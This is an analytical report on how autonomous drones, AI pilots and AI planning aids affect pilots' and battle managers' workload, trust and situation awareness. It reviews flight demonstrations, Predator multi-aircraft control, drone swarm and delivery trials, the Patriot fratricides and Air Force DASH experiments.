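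The request to see a cue only when on the defensive fits research Taylor cites, which recommends correcting people's trust only when it clearly needs correcting. A pilot managing a battle can then ignore the dogfight until something changes. Taylor also warned that the display might have to signal that pilots should trust the AI less, and that a poor display could damage trust even in an AI that performs well.

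### Helping pilots divide their attention

The most encouraging result for proponents comes from *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026). Pilots flew live combat manoeuvres while simulated autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft, and also did non-flying tasks related to the fight. They did this with and without an "attention calibration system" meant to help them divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and doing their other work. The researchers measured the pilots' gaze, head posture, workload, trust and task performance.

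With the system, pilots performed the tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower cognitive workload. Many of the simulator and laboratory studies found a trade-off between workload and performance, or an improvement in only one. Lower workload together with better performance on combat tasks, in a moving aircraft, is close to what proponents predict.

But the autonomy appeared to be flying in both conditions, so its presence cannot explain the difference. The gain came from managing the pilot's attention better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an AI pilot lowers workload compared with flying by hand, but it suggests that pilots benefit more from AI at the controls when they also have help supervising it. This supports Penney's view that engineers have neglected how pilots work with autonomous aircraft.

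The public abstract does not give the number of pilots or the size of the improvements, so it is hard to judge whether the system would make a noticeable difference in combat or whether the result would apply to other pilots. DARPA partly funded the work through ACE.

A likely explanation is that a pilot who doesn't know when the autonomy needs checking has to look up regularly, and most of those looks reveal nothing. Good prompts would spare the pilot many of them. The panel that Vogl and colleagues tested had no such clear benefit, perhaps because knowing where to look is more useful to someone who is busy.

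Pilots would also come to depend on such a system. A pilot who looks up when prompted relies on one piece of software to signal when another needs attention, and may miss a failure that neither detects. The rise in trust is good only if the autonomy is reliable enough to justify it. An experiment could make the autonomy fail without prompting the pilots, and compare how quickly they notice with and without the system. If they notice later with it, some of the fall in workload comes from complacency.

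DARPA has since moved to more ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026) announced that by July 2026 an AI agent was flying a standard F-16, modified so that the pilot could switch between human and AI control. The agency wants to use a group of these aircraft in a successor programme on multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements. Its outgoing manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about combat AI's performance and trustworthiness in real warfare. His successor, Highland, has experience measuring pilots in flight, which may help.

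### Directing another aircraft from the air

The public demonstrations of drone control come closer to the way air forces plan to use CCAs, because the pilot directs a separate aircraft.

| Demonstration | Person in control | Aircraft directed | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 2024 | Battle manager in an airborne L-39 jet | Two L-29s standing in for drones | Which targets to attack |
| Nevada, October 2025 | F-22 pilot in flight | One MQ-20 | Commands for a mock mission |
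| California, February 2026 | F-22 pilot in flight | One MQ-20 | Manoeuvres, waypoints, a patrol and an attack on an airborne threat |
| California, spring 2026 | F-35 pilot on the ground | One MQ-20 | Manoeuvres and waypoints |
| October 2026 | F-22 pilot in flight | One YFQ-44A | High-level tactical directives |

None of the public accounts of these flights report workload ratings. The flights show that the equipment can pass orders to a drone and that the drone can carry them out, both of which are necessary for teaming, but they do not show how much of the pilot's attention this takes.

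The 2024 test came closest to the job of a mission commander, since the battle manager was probably not also flying the L-39. The AI sent its commands straight to the L-29s' autopilots, according to The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets*. The Iowa laboratory, a partner in the test, could also use its methods for tracking pilots' eyes and workload to study a battle manager. Repeating the mission with the battle manager flying the L-39 would show how much flying interferes with managing the battle.

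In the Nevada flight, on 21 October 2025, the pilot gave orders through a tablet. General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20, paid for its part from its own research budget and said it wanted to show "the art of the possible". It was then competing with Anduril for the CCA contract. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reported that, after General Atomics announced the flight, Lockheed said it had "led and orchestrated" the demonstration. Lockheed Martin (2025) described the cockpit controls as "simple and intuitive", a claim about workload that a few Bedford ratings from the pilot could easily have supported.

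The February 2026 flight gave the pilot a wider range of orders. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) lists tactical manoeuvres, waypoint changes, combat air patrol (guarding an area) and engaging an airborne threat. This mix of goals and basic steering is realistic, since pilots in the simulator missions behind Andrews's model also used both. A pilot who mostly orders patrols will have a very different workload from one who keeps moving waypoints, so researchers would need to count each kind of order before they could say much about how demanding the flight was.

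Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* reports that in the F-35 demonstration, the fighter stayed on the ground while its pilot used a tablet to send commands through a satellite to the flying drone. The drone flew for three and a half hours, according to Autonodyne, which makes the tablet software. It sent back its location, height and speed, and the pilot could also have it pass on the tracks of other aircraft that broadcast their positions. This was a useful test of a long-distance link, but with no aircraft to fly and nobody shooting, the pilot could give the tablet full attention. Orders timed in these conditions would give a best case for interaction time in the fan-out formula, and a pilot in combat would probably take longer.

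The October 2026 flight was the first of these with a purpose-built CCA. During the preceding summer, crewed fighters had flown beside both CCA designs, but D'Urso notes that the fighters were not controlling the drones, so photographs of them in formation are not evidence of what a pilot can manage. In October, the F-22 pilot gave the drone orders. High-level directives should take less time than steering, but with only one drone, the pilot never had to decide which drone should do what or notice a problem with one while dealing with another, and these demands grow as a formation gets larger.

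The Air Force may know more than it has published. TWZ points out that nobody outside the classified world knows how much F-22s have already teamed with drones within it. The lack of public workload data is therefore a reason to doubt confident claims about three, five or eight drones per pilot, but doesn't show they are false.

More recent work on larger formations has begun to address coordination among the drones. In November 2026, Stassis reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that software from Shield AI had enabled CCAs to fly together for the first time and carry out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. If drones can coordinate, a pilot may be able to give one order to a group. The German pilots did this with their simulated swarm and did not find the mission harder. The pilot would still need to understand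 what the group was doing well enough to notice when it had chosen the wrong target, but would have fewer chances to learn what it was doing if the drones divided up the work themselves.

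## Evidence from working systems and field exercises

No air force has yet fought with CCAs, but people in other jobs already supervise several machines at once or rely on automation when lives are at stake. An Apache crew directing a drone has the job most like a fighter pilot's, although the detailed public evidence on the crew's workload still comes from simulator studies such as Durbin and Hicks's. In all the other systems with data on one person supervising many vehicles, that person is on the ground.

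### One pilot for four Predators

The US Air Force tried having one pilot control several drones long before it planned CCAs. The MQ-1 Predator was a slow, propeller-driven drone. Its pilot flew it from a ground station, next to a sensor operator who worked the camera. In September 2005, over southern Nevada, testers had one pilot control two Predators, and then four. The U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* quotes an officer from the test unit as saying its pilots were impressed with the new station and the situation awareness it gave them.

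The Predator control system became operational in March 2006 and soon supported a mission over Iraq. The pilot was supposed to attack a target with one Predator while the other three flew near static targets (Dumboski, 2006, *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*). Each drone kept its own sensor operator, so the arrangement saved only pilots, and it worked only if no more than one drone needed the pilot at a time. Lt. Gen. Donald Hoffman, then the Air Force's military deputy for acquisition, said that sensor operators could handle simple jobs such as watching a site, and that the pilot could easily take over if an airstrike was needed (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

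Having one pilot fly several aircraft did not become the normal way to operate. According to SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants* (2009), the Air Force's chief of staff, Gen. Norton Schwartz, said in May 2009 that the service still used one crew for each Predator, which he called "a very Neanderthal way of operating". Two months later, an Air Force briefing by Mathewson (2009) projected manpower savings of 56% if one pilot could fly up to four aircraft. Yet Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit* described the multi-aircraft system as still in testing, more than three years after the Air Force had declared it operational.

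A master's thesis from the Air Force Institute of Technology suggests why multi-aircraft control was hard to make routine. In *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, McGrogan and Schneider (2011) modelled a Predator pilot's shift in IMPRINT. They checked the model with serving pilots and used the pilots' accounts to set the saturation point at a workload score of 60. On quiet missions, the modelled pilot never reached saturation with one or two aircraft, but was saturated 21% of the time with four. Once something happened, workload regularly passed 100, largely because tasks overlapped and the pilot had so much talking to do.

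McGrogan and Schneider also estimated that the Air Force would need 45% fewer pilots if each controlled two aircraft, 60% fewer with three and 67% fewer with four. They assumed that a pilot could cope with any of these ratios. Most of the saving came from the second aircraft, while the third and fourth brought most of the overload. A prototype ground station had a seat for an on-call pilot, who could take over a drone in an emergency or when its mission became busy. This is a sensible safeguard, but the on-call pilot would first have to catch up on the situation, and a single-seat fighter has no second pilot to help.

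Predator crews were already struggling with one aircraft each. A Naval Postgraduate School survey in December 2006 found chronic fatigue among them (Air & Space Forces Magazine). In a later Air Force survey of more than 800 drone crew members, 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress. The researchers linked this stress more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Mica Endsley, the Air Force's outgoing chief scientist, also blamed ground stations "designed by engineers for engineers", whose awkwardly placed displays made operators hunt for information (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

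These findings partly support multi-aircraft control. If it had freed enough pilots to shorten the shifts, crews might have been less tired overall even though each hour was busier. Ratings from a single sortie would not capture that benefit. But the Air Force could instead have used the freed pilots to fly more missions, and demand for Predators was growing fast.

Interest in having one pilot control several drones continued. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that General Atomics was building a demonstration ground station for this purpose. Later, Col. Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's work on remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, said that having people physically fly Predators and Reapers "can't happen in the future" (Air & Space Forces Magazine). In a December 2023 demonstration, a special operations crew controlled three MQ-9 Reapers for about 30 minutes after other ground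 stations had launched them (Air & Space Forces Magazine). This came eighteen years after the first flights with four Predators.

A Predator pilot works from the ground, out of danger, and has a sensor operator for every drone, so the job is easier in these ways than directing CCAs from a fighter. But a Predator needs far more steering than a drone that accepts goals, so its history can't show how many CCAs a pilot could manage. It is more useful for showing how such programmes go wrong. The Air Force planned around quiet surveillance, in which one pilot could easily watch several drones, but a drone watching a quiet site may find a target at any moment.

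### One commander and a hundred robots

One person can supervise many more robots if the robots need less steering. DARPA's OFFSET programme tested swarms of small drones and ground robots at US Army urban training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) ask *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and answer "Yes!", based on exercises at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in November 2021. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 physical vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

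The commander saw a three-dimensional model of the site through a virtual-reality headset. The commander ordered tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building, and software could pick suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes, and drones with low batteries returned on their own. Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments (Oregon State University).

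To estimate workload, the researchers fitted the commander with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software converted these signals into an overall workload score, and the usual threshold for overload was 60. The neural networks that produced the scores came from an earlier experiment in which people did an enlarged version of NASA's four-task battery.

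The score passed the overload threshold in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, or roughly 31 minutes in 17 hours. Four of the twelve shifts had no overload. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, compared with 47 for the software's estimates.

The overload came in clusters, however. A third of it occurred on 16 November, when the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible for distinguished visitors. During the 35-minute visit, 16% of the estimates were above the overload threshold. Many vehicles had blocked one another's paths. The commander would normally have waited for these conflicts to resolve automatically, but with visitors watching, began giving the vehicles new orders early. The longest spell of overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, shortly after the visitors had left, when the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active,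 which the simulated enemy had knocked out and which needed new batteries.

Three and a half minutes is a long time in air combat, where the simulated missions behind Andrews's model averaged only about eight and a half minutes. The commander spent those three and a half minutes finding out which machines needed attention, a task the basic fan-out formula leaves out.

The workload estimates have errors in both directions. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average from an older computer model for visual workload. Visual work was probably the heaviest part of this job, and a constant value would hide its peaks. The noise meter failed so often that they replaced most of its readings with random values around the average. Other errors could make workload look too high, because stress, like physical effort, can raise heart and breathing rates. During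 the visit, the software sometimes rated the commander's physical workload as very high, although the commander was not moving nearly enough to explain it, so some of the recorded overload may have been nervousness.

Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years, so their results show what is possible with expert users. They also had help from team members, who watched over the vehicles' safety and changed batteries, and from the experimenter, who relayed radio messages.

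A fighter pilot could not work in this way. The commander stood or sat in a room, wearing a headset that blocked out everything else, and was not under fire. If a robot stopped, it could wait several minutes for a new order. Printed tags stood in for most of the enemies, so no one had to decide whether a person on a screen was a legitimate target. An officer in a large command aircraft might work in conditions a little closer to these, but with real targets and losses.

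In the exercises, the team wrote its mission plans beforehand, using separate planning software and a simulator, and the commander launched them in phases as information came in. Starting a prepared phase took very little effort. Workload tended to rise when the commander composed new orders on the spot, especially when choosing the vehicles individually. The swarm's autonomy let one person carry out a complicated plan, but changing that plan during the mission was still some of the hardest work.

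### Delivery drones over Dallas

At Wing, a drone-delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, one pilot is responsible for many drones, which fly their deliveries without anyone steering them. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six of the company's certified pilots in a simulator covering part of the Dallas–Fort Worth area.

Each pilot worked two one-hour sessions. In the first, three pilots had ten launch sites and three had 24, with about 30 drones in the air in both cases. In the second, all six had many more drones. During each session, simulated crewed aircraft approached the drones, and near the end the weather became too bad to fly. The researchers estimated workload from body signals, as in the swarm exercises, but this time they could track the pilots' eyes. They also tested awareness by asking, for example, which aircraft was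 behaving most erratically and whether the pilot expected to change the system's status soon.

| Launch sites | Drones in the air, on average | Estimated workload (0–100) | Pilots' own ratings (0–100) | Awareness answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 28.5 | 24.0 | 92.6% |
| 24 | 31 | 29.4 | 20.8 | 92.6% |
| 24 | 76 | 29.2 | 18.4 | 96.3% |

Adams and colleagues found that more than doubling the number of drones made no noticeable difference to Wing pilots' workload, which never came near overload. They say this debunks the theory that more drones mean worse performance. They are probably right about Wing's pilots, even though the session with the most drones always came second, when practice would have made it easier.

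As with the German fighter pilots and their simulated swarm, the number of drones stopped mattering because nobody had to attend to them individually. The pilots overseeing Wing's drones could not reroute one or give it a new job, and their only real decision in the experiment was whether to pause deliveries. They spent most of their time watching for crewed aircraft: 72% of their actions involved the display of other air traffic, and only 17% the display of Wing's drones. An approaching helicopter is as much work to follow with 76 drones in the air as with 27.

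The average awareness score was above 90%, but most pilots failed to respond promptly to bad weather in their first session. They knew roughly when the weather report would change and were supposed to pause deliveries once it turned bad. Four of the six had not done so more than two minutes after the change, and three had still not done so after more than five. As a result, seven of the twelve answers that depended on noticing the weather were wrong. The average stayed high because of the easy questions, nearly all of which were about periods when nothing needed to change. Most pilots caught the bad weather in their second session, when they may have been expecting it.

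The pilots were busy with the traffic display, but their workload was low by every measure, so overload can't explain these lapses. They may have missed the change because the weather report rarely mattered and was only a few lines of text in a corner of the screen. A pilot supervising reliable CCAs in transit could just as easily miss a change in a drone's fuel state, despite ample spare capacity.

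The study also raises doubts about computer models of workload. The pilots' measured scores were below 30, but an IMPRINT model of the same job put average workload at 78 with fewer drones and 92 with more, which would suggest the pilots were overwhelmed. The researchers had already adjusted the model so that each extra drone added less work than the one before. They attribute the gap to the tool's limitations and the lack of good models for this type of supervision. IMPRINT may also exaggerate the work of monitoring CCAs, although Andrews's pilots gave their drones many more orders than Wing's pilots do.

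Of these systems, Wing's operation least resembles a fighter pilot's task. The drones fly known routes, and no one is trying to deceive them or shoot them down. If conditions become dangerous, Wing's pilot can stop sending out drones, whereas a fighter pilot has to keep working in danger. The results are most relevant to drones that need no orders for long periods, such as decoys flying a planned route.

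### How F-16 pilots came to trust an automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots use the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system on real flights, although it does not involve drones. When the software calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. This may save the lives of pilots who black out in a hard turn or are too absorbed in a target to notice the ground.

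Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory tracked pilots' attitudes to the system from 2015 to 2018, surveying 142 F-16 pilots and interviewing 168 in the first year. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) reports that trust varied widely and was "moderate at best". Early errors had made pilots uncertain, many knew little about how the system worked, and some units flew with it switched off.

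Trust was moderate to high in the second year and very high among practically everyone in the third. Lyons attributes much of the change to stories of pilots the system had saved, especially a student whose rescue was caught on video. Pilots also learned to predict the system's behaviour. Chevrons on their display showed when it was close to activating, and instructors had them practise with a related function that recovers the aircraft at the pilot's request. The activation rate rose from about 10% to 34% over the three surveys, so more pilots had experienced it working. The laboratory gave its results to the engineers, who improved the system and by the third year were preparing a fix for unwanted activations.

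This is encouraging for CCAs, because sceptical pilots did come to accept software that takes the controls away from them. But acceptance took years, even though the system has one simple job and no enemy trying to fool it. A pilot who survives a near-crash can also see that the software worked, whereas a drone's choice of target is much harder to judge, even afterwards. Pilots may therefore trust CCAs too little in their early years.

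The surveys measured trust, not workload, and reducing workload was never the system's main purpose. The system does nothing for almost the entire flight, so pilots hardly need to supervise it, but it also frees little attention for planning. Pilots are still supposed to avoid the ground themselves. Very high trust also doesn't prove that pilots' trust was well calibrated, since a video of a dramatic rescue can persuade people more than a failure rate does. Fewer pilots answered each year (only 77 completed the third survey), so some of the rise in trust could reflect who took part.

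### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Too much trust can also kill people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three airmen on board. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had very little time to decide, so they fired.

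The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. This design suited a heavy missile attack, in which people would be too slow to judge every target. But in Iraq there were many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles. Crews with calibrated trust would have relied on the software less there than in the conditions it was built for.

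These crews had learned to do the job by deferring to the machine, and they had few good ways to check its output in the time available, so their failure to check was not simply laziness. Other failures contributed, including problems with the signals that identify friendly aircraft. Automation bias therefore only partly explains the shootings, and telling the operators to be more vigilant would not have been enough to prevent them.

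A Patriot crew has no aircraft to fly, but its decision closely resembles one a fighter pilot may face with CCAs. Software identifies a target, and a person has seconds to approve or refuse an attack, often without an independent view of the target. If pilots learn to approve such requests by default, their workload will be low, but their approval will provide little protection. The board's remedy was to give Patriot operators more involvement and control, which returns some of the automated work to them.

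## Trials of planning aids for pilots and mission commanders

The Patriot crews had seconds to accept or reject a single recommendation. A plan from an AI planning aid takes longer to judge because it may combine several aircraft, weapons and routes. The US Air Force has tested such aids in Las Vegas since April 2025, in experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The users were mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft from a radar plane or a ground centre. They were not flying aircraft themselves, so the results apply better to a mission commander than to a fighter pilot.

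### The 2025 DASH experiments

In each experiment, software teams built tools for one step of battle management, and military crews tried them in simulated combat. DASH 1, in April 2025, tested tools for working out which actions were possible and permitted, such as attacking a target or resupplying a friendly unit. Four companies and an Air Force team wrote the software for US and Canadian battle managers, who worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that average decision time fell to a seventh. Practice on the first scenario may explain part of this drop, but probably not most of it.

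Six companies and one military team took part in DASH 2 in July, which was about choosing the best weapon system for a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, with similar accuracy. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs DASH, recalled a smaller difference in the number of options, with the software producing ten in roughly eight seconds and the operators producing three in 16 minutes. He also said that not all of the software's options were workable (The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

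At DASH 3, in September, US, Canadian and British crews had to devise whole courses of action. For a bomber attack, they might have to choose an approach and arrange refuelling, reconnaissance and the suppression of air defences. Other problems included moving aircraft whose home base had been damaged and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were twice as likely to be workable as those made by people.

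| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Finding possible actions | Choosing a weapon system | Building a course of action |
| Time without AI | Not published | 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time with AI | One-seventh of the unaided time | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Quality | Three times as many valid solutions as people alone, similar error rate | Similar accuracy to people | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |

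Specialists from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected workload data at DASH 2, but the official accounts of the three experiments include no workload results.

### Whose plans improved?

Most of these figures compare software with people, although the Air Force wants people to use the software. At DASH 1, the shorter decision time was for people and software working together, but the count of valid solutions was for the software. The 97% at DASH 3 also describes the software's own plans, and is good evidence that the best tool can plan. To show that battle managers plan better with it, the Air Force would have to publish the share of the managers' final plans that were workable. That share could be above 97% if the managers caught the remaining mistakes, or below it if they rejected good plans or made them worse.

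The best hint about people's own planning comes from 1st Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at the start of DASH 3. Henley reports that she called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Proponents hope for something close to this, with software writing the first draft and a person improving it. But nobody has reported how long the improvements took, or whether the finished plans were better than the ones Nguyen would have made alone.

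The conditions at DASH 3 also favoured the software, as Col. John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the experiments, acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under time pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and weapons data, which people often forgot or misremembered. The company with the best tool had cleaned up all the data and translated the written instructions for its software beforehand, which somebody would also have to do before a real mission.

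The result is still relevant, since a war would also produce unfamiliar problems under stress. But the 97% is for the best of several tools, while the 48% describes typical human performance. Two plans can also both count as "workable" even if one would lose twice as many aircraft as the other, so the figures don't show whether the software's plans were better than the workable ones people made.

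The high score in DASH 3 is also weak evidence that the software had learned to avoid weather-related mistakes. Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH 2 used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy conditions, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that building courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that crews can carry out.

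### How much time does checking take?

Col. Jonathan Zall, one of the officers behind DASH, said the AI was freeing people to make "informed, high-level decisions that require moral judgement" (Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*). That depends partly on how long people spend checking the AI's proposals.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software at DASH 2 was about 400 times faster than people. Claude's figures give the same ratio when measured by time per option, at 0.8 seconds for the software and 320 for people. But a person who reads all ten of the software's options will lose all the time saved if each one takes about 95 seconds to check. Checking takes even longer when software produces more options. Two of the companies' tools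 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. Checking 300 solutions for ten seconds each would take 50 minutes.

A battle manager could go down the list of options and stop at the first workable one. One DASH 2 tool gave valid recommendations 70% of the time, so this would take fewer than two checks on average. At two minutes per check, the manager would finish in about three minutes instead of the 16 needed to check every option, but would miss any better options further down the list.

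Software can also sort the options. Ohlund distinguishes a "human in the loop", who helps to build the decision, from a "human on the loop", who makes the final choice after the computer has ranked and sequenced its recommendations (SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*). A human on the loop does much less checking, but automation bias is harder to avoid because that person may never see the options that the computer ranked low.

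Checking also requires knowledge. To reject the infrared weapon, a battle manager has to know how its sensor works and the weather at the target. The participant with no experience of electronic warfare would have gained the most from software that could plan it, but would also have been among the least able to spot a bad jamming plan. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983.

### What people do with the time they save

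In May 2026 the Air Force combined the tools for all three steps in a larger experiment, MASH. Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could complete five or six in that time with the software (Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The team had also had a week's practice, and the developers were improving the tools during that time.

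If Sochia's account is right, his team used the saved time to take on more taskings, spending about ten minutes on each instead of an hour. That could be very useful in a war, but it is nearly the opposite of having more time to think about a difficult plan. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that the automation let people focus on strategic decisions, but gave no measurements to support this. Ohlund told the outlet that analysis of the data was still under way.

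The Air Force seems to want the faster pace. After DASH 2, Ohlund welcomed the chance to carry out several attacks at once. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the experiments, told SIGNAL Media that the number of decisions available was great, and that "that happens faster and faster". If a tool saves 15 minutes per plan, a commander could give the staff that time to think, but an organisation that values speed will probably have them work on another problem instead.

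An essay in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, argues more broadly that planning before AI took so much labour that staffs had to dwell on complex issues, and that faster tools threaten to leave too little time for judgement. This suggests that some of the slow work was useful thinking. The Munich helicopter pilots who seemed to lose track of their drones after accepting a single proposal are a small example of this problem.

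Research on staff officers doesn't settle whether AI support frees pilots for complex planning. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the effect of generative AI on thinking and decisions in US Army planning as unexplored. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), which draws lessons from a Marine Corps staff college, reports that enthusiasm had outpaced results.

The objection is more persuasive for a campaign that a staff plans over days than for an air battle. If a missile launcher will move in ten minutes, a team that needs 16 minutes to plan will be too late. Ohlund also argues that preparing many courses of action keeps options open as the situation changes. Prepared plans also saved the commanders effort in DARPA's swarm exercises. Planning aids may therefore help pilots most before take-off, when they have time to check the alternatives and are not under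 fire.

A DASH experiment in July 2026 produced the most direct official support for the proponents. Elizabeth Frost, who led it for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said it demonstrated that a well-designed team of people and machines can "effectively free up an operator's cognitive resources" (Henley, in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, 2026). The laboratory assessed runs with and without the companies' software, and a photograph in the article shows specialists analysing workload data during the event. The Air Force therefore apparently can compare workload with and without the software, which most fighter studies cannot do, but the article includes no figures.

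Even a large fall in workload would not show what people did with the freed capacity. The Air Force could test this by giving aided and unaided teams the same number of problems and the same amount of time, then grading their final plans. It could also add some bad options to the software's list to see who notices them. Ohlund says future experiments will include ambiguous problems that require people to weigh trade-offs, which would make the experiments a better test of complex planning.

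### An analyst with an autonomous pilot

In *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested a different way to support planning, in which AI flies the aircraft and a person on board runs the mission. In a flight simulator, 27 people played intelligence analysts on a sea patrol off San Diego. They had to find enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels. To identify each ship, they had to bring the aircraft close enough for its cameras while staying out of range of the enemy ships' weapons.

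Each participant worked with four versions of the autonomous pilot at two levels of difficulty, with 10 ships in the easier missions and 20 in the harder ones.

| Version | Who decides the route | Who avoids enemy weapons | Participants' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | The person | The person | Neutral |
| Collaborative | Shared; the AI can refuse a waypoint without explaining | The person | Negative |
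| Collision avoidance | The person | Shared; the AI suggests detours, and makes them itself if the person does nothing | Clear favourite |
| Search optimisation | The person, who can ask the AI for a better search pattern | The person | Neutral |

Participants liked collision avoidance because it helped them stay out of danger while leaving them full authority over the route. They also said it let them focus on longer-term planning. This is one of the few experiments in which people reported the benefit that proponents promise. Their account is plausible because watching for weapon ranges is a continuous job, and handing over a continuous job saved the most work in the Black Hawk model. The AI in this version also gave people few plans to judge.

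But the evidence is mostly people's opinions. Agbeyibor and colleagues describe overall performance as reasonable, but acknowledge that the design limited comparisons between the versions. They want to use more levels of difficulty in future to isolate each version's effect on mission results. Even the simplest version flew the aircraft by itself, so the experiment can't show how much work an autonomous pilot saves compared with flying by hand.

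Agbeyibor's preliminary results in *Human AI Collaboration* show that workload on NASA-TLX rose and situation awareness fell when there were more ships. High workload was associated with poor mission results. He does not report that any version of the AI lowered workload. Situation awareness was best with search optimisation, in which people had to evaluate the AI's suggestions. This fits the Munich result, since judging a proposal makes a person think about the situation. However, people found a different version of the AI most helpful for planning.

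People who had worked with AI before tended to distrust the AI, while those new to AI tended to expect too much of it and were then less satisfied. Trust ratings had no significant relationship with how well the mission went.

Agbeyibor also describes medical flights in which ten people, nine of them emergency medical technicians, looked after a simulated newborn while an AI pilot flew. They completed the missions with a reasonable workload, but made more errors as the scenarios became more complex. They asked for a way to talk to the AI so that their hands would be free, and wanted it to learn which phases of care were critical so that it would not interrupt at the wrong moment.

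### Giving the drones to someone else

Air forces could also relieve a fighter pilot by having another person direct the drones from the back seat of a two-seat fighter, from a larger command aircraft or from a centre on the ground. In Andrews's model, a pilot who only directed drones had less than half the workload of one who was also fighting.

Analysts often suggest that China developed the J-20S, a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, partly so that the second crew member could direct drones. China has also unveiled a loyal wingman drone, the FH-97A, to fly with fighters such as the J-20. China has revealed little about how the J-20S crew would divide the work, so the aircraft is evidence of interest in the idea but not of how well it works.

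The helicopter studies are a better guide, and they suggest that the pilot would take on some of the controller's other work. A back-seat controller in a fighter could at least talk to the pilot over an intercom, see the same displays and stay close to the drones. But air forces would have to train a second person for each aircraft and put that person in danger.

A command aircraft has room for several battle managers, and they already do similar work with crewed fighters. Lockheed's L-39 flight tried a small version of this. In the most detailed public comparison, CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a Washington think tank's analysis, the best controller depends on the mission:

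| Mission | Suggested controller |
|---|---|
| Hunting enemy fighters or attacking air defences | Pilot leading the formation |
| Defending an area against aircraft and missiles | Commander in a radar aircraft or ground centre |
| Planned strikes on supply lines | Command centre |
| Searching an area for mobile targets | Pilot leading the formation |
| Supporting troops in contact with the enemy | Air controller on the ground with the troops |

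The reasoning is that a pilot can react quickly to local changes, while staff in a command centre see more of the war and can concentrate forces. Most flight planning already happens in command centres, and a pilot's part in it is mainly to change the plan in flight. This weakens the idea that drones will free pilots for complex planning in general.

The two missions that CSIS gives to the pilot are among the hardest and least predictable. A pilot leading an attack on air defences would have to direct drones while avoiding missiles. A command centre would take over in planned strikes, which probably leave the pilot with more time anyway. This division of labour would therefore provide the least relief where pilots need it most. As a remedy, CSIS proposes a set of prepared missions that the pilot can assign quickly. In one example, a flight leader who meets more enemy aircraft than expected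 sends her drones to jam and harass them while the crewed fighters pull back to reassess. This could free time for planning if the drones needed little attention in the meantime.

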